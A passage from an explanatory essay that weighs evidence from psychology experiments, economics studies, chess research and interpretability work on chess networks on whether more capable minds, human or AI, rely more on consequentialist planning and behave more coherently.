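| Usual screen, won | Repeats the choice | Repeats the choice |
| Unusual screen, won | Repeats the choice | Switches |
| Usual screen, lost | Switches | Switches |
| Unusual screen, lost | Switches | Repeats the choice |

A model-based learner calculates the chance of a coin from each choice. If the best orange picture yields a coin 70 percent of the time and the best blue one 40 percent, picking right gives a 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 61 percent chance, and picking left gives 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 49 percent.

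Real players mix the two methods, so researchers look at how often each player repeats a choice in each of the four cases. Suppose a player repeats her first choice 80 percent of the time after a win on the usual screen and 65 percent after a win on the unusual one. After losses, the figures are 60 and 70 percent. Reaching the usual screen therefore makes her 15 points more likely to repeat her choice after a win and 10 points less likely after a loss. The difference between +15 and −10, 25 points, measures how model-based she is. A purely model-free player would score 0, because which screen she reached would not affect whether she repeated her choice. Gillan and colleagues used a statistical model that follows the same logic.

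The score is relevant to the reliance claim because players can win coins without planning, and nobody asks them to plan. It is also somewhat related to the outcome-revaluation test, in which rats that act from habit keep pressing a lever for food they no longer like. Gillan and colleagues cite earlier work in which people with high model-based scores were less likely to keep acting from habit after an outcome lost its value. People's model-free scores did not predict this, so the game seems to measure planning better than habit.

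### Intelligence, spare capacity and planning

Gillan and colleagues tested samples of 548 and 1,413 people in the United States. In both samples, people with higher IQs were more model-based and older people were less so. In the larger sample, men were also slightly more model-based than women. This is the general sort of sex difference Tallinn had in mind, but it concerns planning to win small coins, and someone can plan well without wanting power.

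The researchers were mainly interested in compulsive behaviour, which appears in conditions such as obsessive-compulsive disorder and addiction. They combined answers from nine questionnaires into three broad groups of symptoms, one of which was compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts. People who scored one standard deviation higher on this group were 17 percent less model-based. (A standard deviation measures how spread out a group's scores are; on an IQ test it is 15 points.) Anxiety and depression had no such effect.

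The 17 percent figure already accounts for IQ, age and gender. Two people with the same IQ may therefore differ in how much they plan because one is more prone to compulsions. *Neural mechanisms underlying cognitive inflexibility in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, a later review, suggests that weaker model-based control may let people fall back on habit more. Intelligence is at most one of several things that determine how much people rely on planning.

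Other experiments suggest why intelligence might matter. In *The Curse of Planning* (2013), Otto, Gershman and colleagues had people play a game of this kind while doing a demanding second task. With less attention to spare, the players relied more on model-free learning, and the balance between it and planning changed from one round to the next. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between people, because the researchers changed how much capacity a player had available. A person with more working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind at once, may find planning easier and so do more of it.

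In another 2013 paper, *Working-memory capacity protects model-based learning from stress*, Otto, Raio and colleagues reported that sudden stress made people less model-based, but affected those with a large working memory less. Later findings on stress are mixed. *How Accumulated Real Life Stress Experience and Cognitive Speed Interact on Decision-Making* tested 95 healthy people and found that those with both a stressful recent life and low mental speed made less model-based choices. In *Stress enhances model-free reinforcement learning only after negative outcome*, stress made people quicker to abandon an option after a bad result but did not change the model-based part of their choices.

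Intelligent people may also score higher on the game partly because they understand its instructions better. Feher da Silva and Hare (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, gave players more detailed instructions and found that their choices became almost entirely model-based. Many players in ordinary versions misunderstood the game. Someone who plans carefully but misunderstands the rules can seem to be acting partly from habit. Gillan and colleagues made players answer three questions about the rules before starting but allowed unlimited attempts, so some may have passed without understanding much.

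Planning in this game also earns very little. In the example above, picking the right-hand picture raises the chance of a coin by 12 percentage points, which is worth 3 cents. Gillan and colleagues' players earned an average bonus of 54 cents for the whole session. In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016), Kool, Cushman and Gershman showed that planning does not lead to better results in the original game. A player who cared only about outcomes might reasonably decide not to plan. Players who said they disliked puzzles or complex problems planned less, and the researchers took this as a sign of how much they had engaged with the game. A high planning score may partly reflect how much someone enjoys such problems.

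### Consistent and patient people

Economists have studied how intelligence relates to two traits that a consequentialist might have. One is consistency between choices, which is a kind of coherence. The other is patience, which affects how far ahead a person plans.

In *Cognitive Skills Affect Economic Preferences, Strategic Behavior, and Job Attachment*, Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2009) tested about 1,000 trainee truck drivers in the United States. The trainees took tests of abstract reasoning and arithmetic, and played Hit 15 against a computer. In this game, players take turns adding one, two or three points to a total, and whoever reaches 15 wins. A player who brings the total to 11 can always win on the next turn, because the opponent can only reach 12, 13 or 14. Working backward, a good player also aims for 7 and 3.

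Trainees with better scores were more patient and more willing to take gambles with good odds. They were also better at predicting what other people would do in a game that rewarded cooperation. Outside the laboratory, they were more likely to stay in the job long enough to avoid a large financial penalty for leaving early, and planning ability predicted this especially strongly. This result is valuable because it concerns a real decision with consequences months away. It still partly reflects ability, since trainees who stayed may simply have understood the contract better when they signed it.

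Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) measured consistency among more than 1,000 Dutch adults in *Who Is (More) Rational?*. Each participant made 25 choices about dividing money between two accounts, knowing that only one, picked at random, would pay out. The exchange rate between the accounts changed each time. Suppose a participant picks division A when he could have had B with money left over, and another time picks B when he could have had A with money left over. No utility function that always favours more money can explain both choices.

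The researchers scored each person by how far the budgets would have to shrink for all such contradictions to disappear. A score of 1 means there were none, and a score of 0.9 means the budgets would have to shrink by 10 percent. People with more education and higher incomes tended to be more consistent. On average, a person whose score was one standard deviation higher belonged to a household with 15 to 19 percent more wealth. The association remained after the researchers allowed for a range of other differences between people.

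But a person can get a perfect score without planning. A woman who always puts equal amounts into the two accounts out of habit will never contradict herself. Her choices fit a utility function that depends only on the worse of the two results, even if she has never thought about results. The Dutch study is therefore evidence about coherence, and only indirectly about consequentialist cognition.

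Patience is the best-studied of these traits. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later, such as $80 today or $100 in a year. Delay discounting is how much less a reward is worth to someone because they have to wait for it. *Delay Discounting and Intelligence* (Shamosh and Gray, 2008) combined 24 studies and found an average correlation of −0.23 between delay discounting and intelligence, meaning that more intelligent people tended to be more patient. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) surveyed about 80,000 people in 76 countries and found that those who rated their own mathematical skills highly also tended to be more patient.

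Correlations range from −1 to 1, and the correlation of 0.23 between intelligence and patience is fairly weak. Intelligence accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in patience between people. If you picked two people at random and guessed that the more intelligent one was also more patient, you would be right about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if you tossed a coin.

A thorough consequentialist can also be impatient. A man who expects to die in six months should take the $80 today, and so should someone who doubts that the experimenter will pay in a year. Patience is relevant to Carlsmith's worry about power-seeking, which depends on how far into the future a system's concerns extend. But these studies cannot separate caring more about next year from being better at working out that waiting for the $100 earns a 25 percent return.

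### Biases that intelligence does not remove

*On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) provides some of the strongest evidence against the analogy. Across seven studies, Stanovich and West compared students' susceptibility to well-known thinking errors with their cognitive ability. Many of the errors were almost unrelated to ability. Bright students were about as likely as others to let money they had already spent influence their decisions and to judge a decision by its outcome rather than by what the decider knew, and they favoured their own side of an argument about as much.

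Several of these errors are failures to choose by consequences. Someone who sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive makes this mistake, since the money is gone whether she stays or leaves. Other students changed their answer when a description changed from lives saved to lives lost, although the numbers stayed the same. If intelligence made people rely more on outcomes in general, it should reduce both errors.

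In a further experiment, Stanovich and West found that ability did help with some problems, such as guessing which of two events will come next. Suppose a light is red 70 percent of the time and green 30 percent, in random order. Many people guess red 70 percent of the time, which makes them right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of the time. Always guessing red would make them right 70 percent of the time, and more able students were more likely to see this.

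Stanovich and West's explanation is that to correct a quick answer, a person has to notice that it may be wrong, know a better method, and have the capacity to apply that method. Intelligence helps most with applying the method. A student who sees only one version of the problem about lives has no reason to suspect that the wording matters, so she never uses her intelligence on it. If she saw both versions together, she might notice that they were the same and answer them the same way. This is close to the difference between the ability claim and the reliance claim, because intelligent people can reason better about outcomes but may not do so unless something prompts them.

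Most of these participants were university students, who vary less in ability than the general public, so their results would understate any relationship between intelligence and avoiding an error. If the correlation is 0.3 in the whole population, it will be only about 0.19 in a group whose abilities are 60 percent as spread out. That is still larger than the near-zero correlations found for many biases, but the narrower range of ability makes weak relationships easy to miss.

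In *Understanding the Relationship Between Rationality and Intelligence*, Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2023) found a much closer connection. They gave 331 people several tests of each, and used what the tests had in common to reduce the effect of errors in any single one. Rationality and intelligence correlated at 0.54, which is still far from perfect, and only some of the rationality tests had enough in common to measure a shared ability. The two studies are compatible if intelligence helps people solve problems they recognize as problems but helps much less with biases they don't notice.

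Studies of moral dilemmas say little about this question because they measure what people judge to be morally right, which has little to do with how they choose their own actions. Psychologists often ask whether it would be right to push one person off a bridge to save five others from a runaway trolley. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (Paxton, Ungar and Greene, 2012) found that people who had just worked through problems with tempting but wrong answers were more likely to accept this kind of sacrifice. But a person can say yes from a memorized rule that five lives count for more than one, or say no after carefully predicting how people would react to such killings. The answers don't even seem to be a good measure of support for consequentialism as a moral theory, since *‘Utilitarian’ Judgments in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Do Not Reflect Impartial Concern for the Greater Good*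 (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2015) reported that people who accepted these sacrifices were not especially concerned about the welfare of others in general.

### Noise, schooling and tests with right answers

Even where intelligence correlates with planning, consistency or patience, it may not be the cause. Some people pay little attention to experiments, particularly online. Someone who clicks at random will do badly on the IQ test, look inconsistent in their choices, and show no sign of planning in the two-step task. A few such people are enough to create a correlation, even if intelligence has no effect on how anyone else decides. Gillan and colleagues removed about 15 percent of participants, mostly for signs of inattention such as pressing the same key nearly every time. That removes the worst cases, but not everyone who was half paying attention.

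Random answers can also make intelligence look related to preferences when it isn't. Suppose everyone given a list of ten gambles would really accept seven of them. Someone who tosses a coin for each will accept about five and seem unusually cautious. If the gambles are worse, so that everyone would really accept only three, the same coin-tosser will still accept about five but now seem unusually bold. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) tested this in an experiment with members of the Danish public, reported in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability: Preferences or Noise?* By changing the list, they could make people with lower cognitive ability appear more or less cautious than others. They concluded that ability was related to random choice, not to how much risk people wanted to take. The same problem may affect studies of patience that use a single list.

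Imprecise measures can also make the correlation between two traits look weaker than it is. Gillan and colleagues estimated IQ from only five scored puzzles, chosen by a computer to suit each person. In a trial run, the scores correlated at 0.77 with scores on a much longer standard test. If 60 percent of the variation in one measure and 50 percent of the variation in the other reflected real differences between people, an observed correlation of 0.2 would correspond to a real one of 0.2 ÷ √(0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.37. So the published correlations could be too high if careless answers affect both tests at once, or too low if they affect each test separately.

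Schooling is another possible cause. More intelligent people tend to spend longer in education, where they may learn about probability, interest rates and planning ahead. *The Role of Education Interventions in Improving Economic Rationality* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2018) studied female secondary-school students in Malawi, some of whom were randomly chosen to receive a year of financial support for their education. Four years later, those students made more consistent choices than the others, even after the researchers allowed for changes in cognitive skills. If schooling can make people more consistent without making them more intelligent, it probably also explains some of the difference between educated and uneducated Dutch adults. The consistency of an AI system may likewise depend on its training as well as its capability.

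Finally, many of these tests have a right answer, and intelligent people are better at finding right answers whatever they care about. A brilliant person who strictly followed rules would win at Hit 15 and see that always guessing red is best, but he might still keep a promise when doing so was badly against his interests. He never has to choose between a good outcome and a rule he accepts in these tests, so they can't show whether intelligence weakens his commitment to the rule. A better experiment would let people earn more by breaking a promise with no chance of anyone finding out, and would make sure that everyone understood how much they could gain. If intelligent people kept their promises as often as others, that would be direct evidence against the exclusivity claim.

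### From people to much more capable minds

Suppose, in spite of all this, that intelligence really does make people rely more on planning, with a correlation of 0.2. This figure is invented, but it is close to the one for patience. A straight line through the data gives the prediction

$$\text{planning}=0.2\times\text{intelligence}$$

where both are in standard deviations above the average. Someone with an IQ of 115, one standard deviation up, should rely on planning 0.2 standard deviations more than the average person. That puts her at about the 58th percentile, so if you lined up 100 people by how much they plan, she would be slightly past the middle.

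At an IQ of 175, which is five standard deviations above average, the line predicts one standard deviation more planning, or about the 84th percentile. That is a much larger effect, but about 15 in 100 people at this level would still plan less than the average person.

The prediction for an IQ of 115 is fairly safe because studies include plenty of people with IQs around that level. Only about one person in 3.5 million has an IQ of 175, so Gillan and colleagues' larger study would need to be about 2,500 times bigger to include one such person on average. The prediction for 175 is therefore extrapolated entirely from people with much lower IQs.

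A small bend in the line would change the answer completely. Consider

$$\text{planning}=0.2x+c\,(x^2-1)$$

where *x* is intelligence in standard deviations and *c* sets how much the line bends. If intelligence follows the usual bell-shaped curve, the correlation can be exactly 0.2 whether *c* is zero, slightly negative or slightly positive.

| Intelligence above average | Straight line (*c* = 0) | Bends down (*c* = −0.03) | Bends up (*c* = 0.03) |
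|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| 5 standard deviations | 1.00 | 0.28 | 1.72 |

A straight line, one that bends downward and one that bends upward all predict the same level of planning at an IQ of 115. At 175, they predict planning at roughly the 84th, 61st and 96th percentiles, respectively. Either bend would account for less than 0.2 percent of the differences between people, so a study of 1,413 people would be more likely to miss it than find it. The line might bend upward if planning is worthwhile only for people who can do it very well. Very able people might also learn so fast that they can soon act on intuition, as chess masters sometimes do, which would bend the line downward.

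Even a perfectly measured curve would describe only people. Everyone in these studies had a human brain, grew up among other people and, if Byrnes is right, took pleasure in their approval. These things stay roughly constant while intelligence varies, so the data can't show what would happen to a very intelligent mind that lacked them.

The IQ scale also depends on comparisons between people. A score of 175 means someone did better than almost everybody else on tests made for humans, and there is no agreed way to place an AI system on that scale. A language model may be far better than any person at some tasks and worse than a child at others.

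## Chess players and chess programs as a test case

Chess rates people and machines on the same kind of scale, called Elo, based on their results against other players. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 76 percent of the points between them. Researchers can also estimate how far ahead a player looks. If capability makes minds rely more on planning, stronger players should look further ahead.

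### How far ahead masters look

In the 1940s Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist and chess master, asked players to think aloud while they chose a move. The grandmasters he studied, who were among the best players in the world, found better moves faster than players rated about 400 rating points lower, but they didn't reliably look deeper or consider more positions. Even the grandmasters seldom examined more than 100 continuations before deciding.

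In *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, Gobet (1998) repeated the experiment with 48 Swiss players, 12 at each of four skill levels. They had up to 30 minutes to find the best move in one of de Groot's positions without touching the pieces. The table gives the averages for each level. A half-move is a move by one player.

| Level | Rating | Positions considered | Depth in half-moves | First moves considered |
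|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 2317 | 58 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Experts | 2101 | 58 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Class A | 1903 | 57 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| Class B | 1699 | 34 | 2.9 | 4.8 |

Stronger players looked deeper, but only by about 0.6 of a half-move for every 200 rating points. The masters considered about as many positions as players 400 points weaker, but these positions came from half as many first moves. A class A player searched the longest line, 23 half-moves. Gobet suspects that this player didn't know when to stop, perhaps because he couldn't judge the positions he imagined until he reached a very simple endgame.

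Chess masters who see a position from a real game for a few seconds can put most of the pieces back in place, while weaker players remember far fewer. When the pieces are placed at random, the masters lose nearly all of this advantage. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon concluded that masters store a great many familiar patterns in memory, which bring good moves to mind and make a large search unnecessary.

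A master may even prefer a familiar pattern to a better plan. Gobet describes experiments by Pertti Saariluoma in which players could force checkmate in two ways, and masters usually chose the familiar way although it took more moves. Saariluoma also found that search first rose and then fell with skill. Masters rated around 2200 examined 52 positions on average, while an international master and a grandmaster examined only 23. Two players are too few to establish a trend, but Gobet offers a plausible explanation. Improving players first learn which moves go with which patterns, so they can search faster and deeper. Later they learn to evaluate more positions at sight, so they need less search.

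The difficulty of the position also affects how much strong players search. De Groot's position may have been too easy for masters, since a good judge of the resulting positions never has to look more than nine half-moves ahead. In *Adaptive expert decision making*, Campitelli and Gobet (2004) used much more complex positions and found that stronger players searched considerably more, and deeper. The search figures for their strongest players were sometimes ten times those in earlier studies. Campitelli and Gobet concluded that experts can search extensively or choose quickly by recognition, depending on what the task requires. Russek and colleagues (2025) similarly found that chess players spend longer on moves where extra calculation would help more.

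A master can plan better than a beginner but does not always do so. This fits the ability claim well. The reliance claim is harder to judge because studies of difficult positions leave out the many moves a master plays almost immediately.

### Firefighters and recognition

In the 1980s, the American psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues found something similar outside chess when they interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult decisions. The commanders rarely described comparing options. They usually recognized the kind of fire they were facing and thought of a suitable response straight away. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making.

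In Klein's account, a commander who has time also imagines carrying out the response that recognition suggests, and changes or drops it if he foresees a problem. He might think of sending a crew up the stairs, picture the stairs giving way, and order a ladder instead. He predicts consequences to find a response that will work, without ranking every response he could make. He still meets Arbital's four requirements for a consequentialist, though he searches very little.

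Interviews are weak evidence about how much people plan, because a commander may forget an option that he considered for half a second. Experiments with fast chess give some evidence that strong players' skill does not come mainly from long calculation. According to Gobet, strict time limits do not harm their performance much.

### Planning depth in a simpler game

Chess is hard to study partly because psychologists can't predict individual players' moves accurately. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues therefore used a simpler game in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023). Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game still has about 12 million billion unfinished positions, far too many to memorize.

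The researchers built a computer model of a human player. It gives each position a rough score by counting patterns, such as three pieces in line, and then explores the most promising continuations. It also misses some patterns at random, as people do. The researchers adjusted the model to match a person's moves, which let them estimate how far ahead that person planned. The model also predicted response times and where players looked on the board. Observers who tried to tell its moves from a person's were right only 55 percent of the time.

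Thirty people then played five sessions against the computer. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, or roughly one move in all. They gained about 90 rating points, of which the researchers attributed 36 to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. The players did not get better at judging how much each pattern was worth. They also played faster in the later sessions, so the extra depth did not come from taking more time.

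The researchers found the same increase among 1,000 people who had played at least 100 games on a mobile app. These players started out worse at judging the patterns but improved with practice.

In another experiment, players had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. With more time, they looked further ahead but didn't play any better. Judging by the model, they also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled out the benefit.

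These results fit with Chase and Simon's better than they first appear to. Experts at four-in-a-row were better at remembering the patterns that mattered, and van Opheusden and colleagues think this lets them evaluate more positions per second and so search deeper. Recognition would then speed up planning as well as replace some of it. Most of these players had also only just learned the game. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* contrasts the shallow simulation of people facing an unfamiliar game with a model of experienced players that searches about five moves deep. De Groot's weaker players had years of practice, so the people he compared may already have gained most of the search depth they ever would.

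The estimates of depth, usually between four and six moves, depend on the model. The model often keeps searching after it has settled on a move, and when the researchers made it stop earlier, the estimates were lower but still increased with practice.

### How a program searches

A chess program that searches builds a tree of possible moves, replies and replies to those replies. It can't usually reach the end of the game, so it stops somewhere and estimates White's chances in each position it has reached. Then it works backward, assuming that each side will choose what is best for itself. For a search of two half-moves, White's choice is

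$$a^*=\arg\max_a\ \min_b\ V(s_{ab})$$

where *a* is White's move, *b* is Black's reply, *s* with the subscript *ab* is the position after both, and *V* is White's estimated chance of winning from there.

Suppose White has two moves. After the first, Black's possible replies leave White with a 60 or 55 percent chance of winning. After the second, they leave White with a 30 or 90 percent chance. White should play the first move, which guarantees at least 55 percent, because Black would answer the second with the reply that leaves White with 30. A program that has already examined the first move can reject the second as soon as it finds that reply, without examining any others.

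A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so looking four half-moves ahead means considering 30 × 30 × 30 × 30, or 810,000, sequences, and looking six ahead means considering 729 million. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, uses a neural network to select which sequences to examine. One part of the network suggests moves and another estimates who will win. The search spends most of its time on moves that look promising, and the program plays the move it has explored most.

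Even this kind of program relies partly on something like habit. The estimates at the ends of its branches come from training or rules of thumb, and the search only combines them.

### Strong chess without search

A network can also choose a move without building a tree. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, showed how strongly such a network can play. They took 10 million human games from Lichess, a chess website, and had Stockfish 16, a leading search program, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict these estimates. The transformer scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score.

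The network reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast games on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Memorization can't explain this rating, because almost every new game soon reaches a position nobody has played before. The table compares the network with other programs in a tournament the researchers ran. Those ratings aren't comparable with Lichess ratings.

| Program | Searches when choosing? | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
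|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, move-suggesting network | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, full program | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, move-suggesting network | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, full program | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, as used for training | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Search still helps a great deal. Leela's full program is 566 rating points stronger than its move-suggesting network alone, so it should score about 96 percent in games between them. Ruoss and colleagues' network is also about 400 rating points weaker than the version of Stockfish it learned from.

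Each of the network's predictions of the chance of winning is a single stored judgement that leaves out the moves in between. The network may seem to be choosing by consequences, but like the habitual rat, it would need new training if the aim of the game changed.

The networks' lack of a plan sometimes showed in their play. In one game, the smallest of the researchers' three networks could force checkmate in three moves or in five, and it gave both options the highest possible score. A network that is given only the current position may switch from one winning plan to another and end up with a draw. Ruoss and colleagues solved this by letting Stockfish choose among the network's top moves in completely winning positions, so the Lichess rating partly reflects Stockfish's search.

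Later work has improved on these results. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) closed the gap with the full AlphaZero on puzzles by changing how the network's errors were scored in training, and Ruoss and colleagues adopted the change. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team (2024) aimed for playing strength, and their chess-specific networks beat ordinary transformers of similar size while using less computation. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tests another network of this kind on positions unlike those in its training, and interprets the results as a sign that the network can combine what it has learned in new ways.

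This is strong evidence that a system can play well without planning during a game. It doesn't show that planning is unnecessary, because Stockfish did the planning beforehand and training compressed the results into the network.

### Look-ahead inside a network

A network that doesn't build a search tree may still calculate future moves internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests for this in Leela's move-suggesting network, with the external search turned off. The network has 15 layers, and each one updates a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, the numbers for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

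The researchers ran the network on a slightly altered board, copied its internal values for one square into its run on the original board, and measured the change in the probability it gave the right move. Across about 22,500 puzzles, replacing the values for the square the player would move to on their following turn had an average effect equivalent to cutting that probability from 50 to 13 percent. Replacing those for the most important unrelated square would have cut it only to about 37 percent.

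Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first move. Setting just one of its numbers to zero sometimes changed the network's answer. A simple program they trained to read the later move from the network's internal numbers was right 92 percent of the time.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles, discarded those that a weaker network could solve, and kept only those that Leela solved, so the positions were not typical. Their results show that Leela sometimes looks ahead, but not how often it does so in a normal game.

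*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this to longer puzzles. The network used information about moves up to seven half-moves into a sequence, though the evidence for the seventh was weak. It also evaluated more than one line of play. When Cruz disrupted the squares involved in one line, the network often played the other. How much it looked ahead depended heavily on the type of position.

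Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the network can find a winning move by looking ahead and still not play it. They worked out which move it would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different move. All the signs of look-ahead were still there. Most of the winning moves involved a sacrifice, and in 68 percent of cases the network chose a quiet move instead.

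Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. When they altered the network's internal numbers so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 72 percent of these puzzles. Training on these positions would have favored the winning move, because Leela's network learns to match the results of its own search, and 93 percent of that search went to the winning move when the researchers ran it on the puzzles. Safe play probably works well in ordinary games, and the network carries it over to positions where it fails. The last layer still improves play overall, since without it the network's rating would fall from 2268 to 1670.

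A rat can be able to act for an outcome and still act from habit, and the same thing happens here within a single pass through a network. When Sandmann and colleagues turned the external search back on and gave it enough time, Leela found the winning moves after all.

Strong play can therefore come from planning at the moment of choice, from planning that training has compressed into habit, or from look-ahead hidden inside a network. Leela's training combines all of these. Search improves on the network's first suggestions, the network learns to suggest those better moves immediately, and the next search starts from them. Training improves both Leela's habits and its planning, so we can't infer from its rating how much it relies on either. Even a program that seems to play entirely from habit may be looking ahead internally.

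### Superhuman players with different styles

People might say that a weak chess program likes to move its pawns or tries to control the centre. Yudkowsky also argues on Arbital that once a program becomes far better than any person, no such description should take priority over the fact that its moves will win. He calls such a program instrumentally efficient.

A commenter on the entry wasn't sure about Yudkowsky's claim. He imagined two superhuman programs, UberTal and UberPetrosian, named after the world champions Mikhail Tal, a daring attacker, and Tigran Petrosian, a cautious defender. He asked whether it would contradict the claim if an expert who could beat neither program could still watch a game between them and reliably tell which was which.

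It would not, provided that their styles never lower their chances of winning. Suppose an attacking move and a quiet move both give a 64 percent chance of winning. UberTal can attack, UberPetrosian can play the quiet move, and both are efficient. In another position, where the quiet move gives 64 percent and the attack only 60, an efficient UberTal has to play the quiet move. If it attacks anyway, it isn't efficient, and "it likes to attack" predicts its play better than "it plays to win".

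The commenter also wondered whether style might fade as programs moved further beyond human ability. Styles that make a program play worse should fade, but others could remain. With perfect play on both sides, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, so many moves are equally good. Even a perfect player would have to choose between them, and could consistently choose the more aggressive one.

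Leela's network has a style that leads it to make some mistakes. In the puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues studied, "it plays safe" predicts its moves better than "it plays to win". More search removes many of these mistakes, which supports Yudkowsky's claim about the general direction. But a person may not notice the mistakes that remain in a superhuman program's play, while a stronger program could find several.

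The makers of these programs trained them only to play well, so none of this shows that a capable mind would lose its other commitments.

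## Evidence that smarter systems behave less coherently

On Arbital, Yudkowsky suggests that humans are more powerful than mice because humans are better consequentialists. A hungry person can imagine a spear and throw it at an animal, and someone who wants a well-lit room can imagine a solar panel.

This supports the ability claim, although people also have hands, language and thousands of years of other people's inventions, and nobody could build a solar panel alone. It doesn't show that a person's choices are more coherent than a mouse's. Some researchers think they are less coherent, and that AI systems may also become less coherent as they become more capable.

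### Why animals may choose more consistently than people

In 2013 the psychologist Keith Stanovich tried to explain why other animals sometimes satisfy the axioms of rational choice better than people do. In experiments, people have often violated axioms such as transitivity and independence. According to the philosopher António Zilhão in *Cognition and Rationality*, Stanovich thought the cause was the complexity of human minds, because simpler minds can satisfy the axioms more easily. Another common explanation is that people lack the computing power to do better.

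Stanovich gave three reasons why people break the axioms. People take more of the context into account. A dinner guest may leave the last slice of cake but take a slice if there are two, so she seems to reverse her preference between cake and no cake. People also care about what an act symbolizes, as when someone votes in an election that one vote won't decide. And they judge their own desires, which a mouse presumably doesn't. A smoker may want a cigarette and wish that he didn't, so he buys a packet on Monday and throws it away on Tuesday. As the LessWrong post *New paper from Keith Stanovich (one of my favorite cognitive scientists)* summarizes it, people break the axioms partly because they are rational.

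The ability to judge one's own desires can also help resolve the conflict between them. If the smoker decides he really does want to quit, he can see a doctor and stay away from smoky bars.

Zilhão illustrates the difference between species with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. People tend to reject low offers as unfair, and most proposers expect this and offer a fair share. In 2007 Jensen, Call and Tomasello tested chimpanzees on a version of the game. The proposers nearly always made selfish offers, and the responders accepted almost any offer above zero. Scientific American's *Are Chimps More Rational than Humans?* reports that economists call such players "rational maximizers".

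But rejecting a low offer doesn't violate the axioms. If a woman values a dollar at 1 and being treated unfairly at −3, she should reject an unfair offer of one dollar, and she can do so every time without contradicting herself. The game does show that people, who are much better at planning than chimpanzees, will give up a gain for the sake of fairness. This is some evidence against the exclusivity claim, unless people reject low offers to get better ones later.

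Zilhão also doubts that animals are especially consistent. He uses the biologist Alex Kacelnik's distinction between three meanings of "rational": reasoning from beliefs and desires, making consistent choices, and behaving in ways that spread one's genes. Stanovich assumed that natural selection would make animals' choices consistent unless a complicated mind interfered. Zilhão replies that researchers have clearly observed inconsistent preferences in animals, and that some of these may help the animals reproduce. A bird might take a small, certain meal when it is hungry and gamble on a larger one when it is full. Its preferences seem to reverse, but an observer who counts hunger as part of the situation can call them consistent. Zilhão warns that if observers always do this, the claim that animals are consistent becomes trivial. He concludes that people and other animals do not differ much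 in how consistent they are.

### A survey of animals, people, organizations and machines

In a 2023 blog post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then an AI researcher at Google, tested a similar hypothesis, that agents tend to become less coherent as they become more intelligent. He thought that common fears about superintelligent AI assumed it would be "supercoherent", meaning that it would pursue a well-defined goal much more consistently than any person or institution does. He finds people inconsistent and self-defeating, even though they seem to be the cleverest creatures on the planet.

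He recruited 14 people he knew, all of whom had or were working toward a PhD and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them drew up lists of machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five people, one of whom had also listed the organisms, then ranked all 60 entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Nobody ranked the entries by both qualities or knew the hypothesis, and each judge received the entries in a random order.

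Sohl-Dickstein told the judges of intelligence to consider only each entity's capability, not how effectively the entity used it. He asked the judges of coherence one question in three ways: how well a single fixed utility function would explain the entity's behaviour, how well that behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and to what degree the entity was not "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

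Within each category (living creatures, individual people, organizations and machine-learning models), entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. Across categories, the judges considered machine-learning models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence, but they may not have known how to compare such different things. At least one judge ranked every organization above every individual in intelligence, because organizations are made up of people.

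The result for people seems to conflict with the Dutch study of choices between accounts, in which more educated adults tended to be more consistent. But the Dutch study recorded people's choices, whereas the survey recorded opinions about people. The survey also covered a narrow range of people, because whoever chose them didn't want to name anyone widely considered stupid.

### What the judges may have measured

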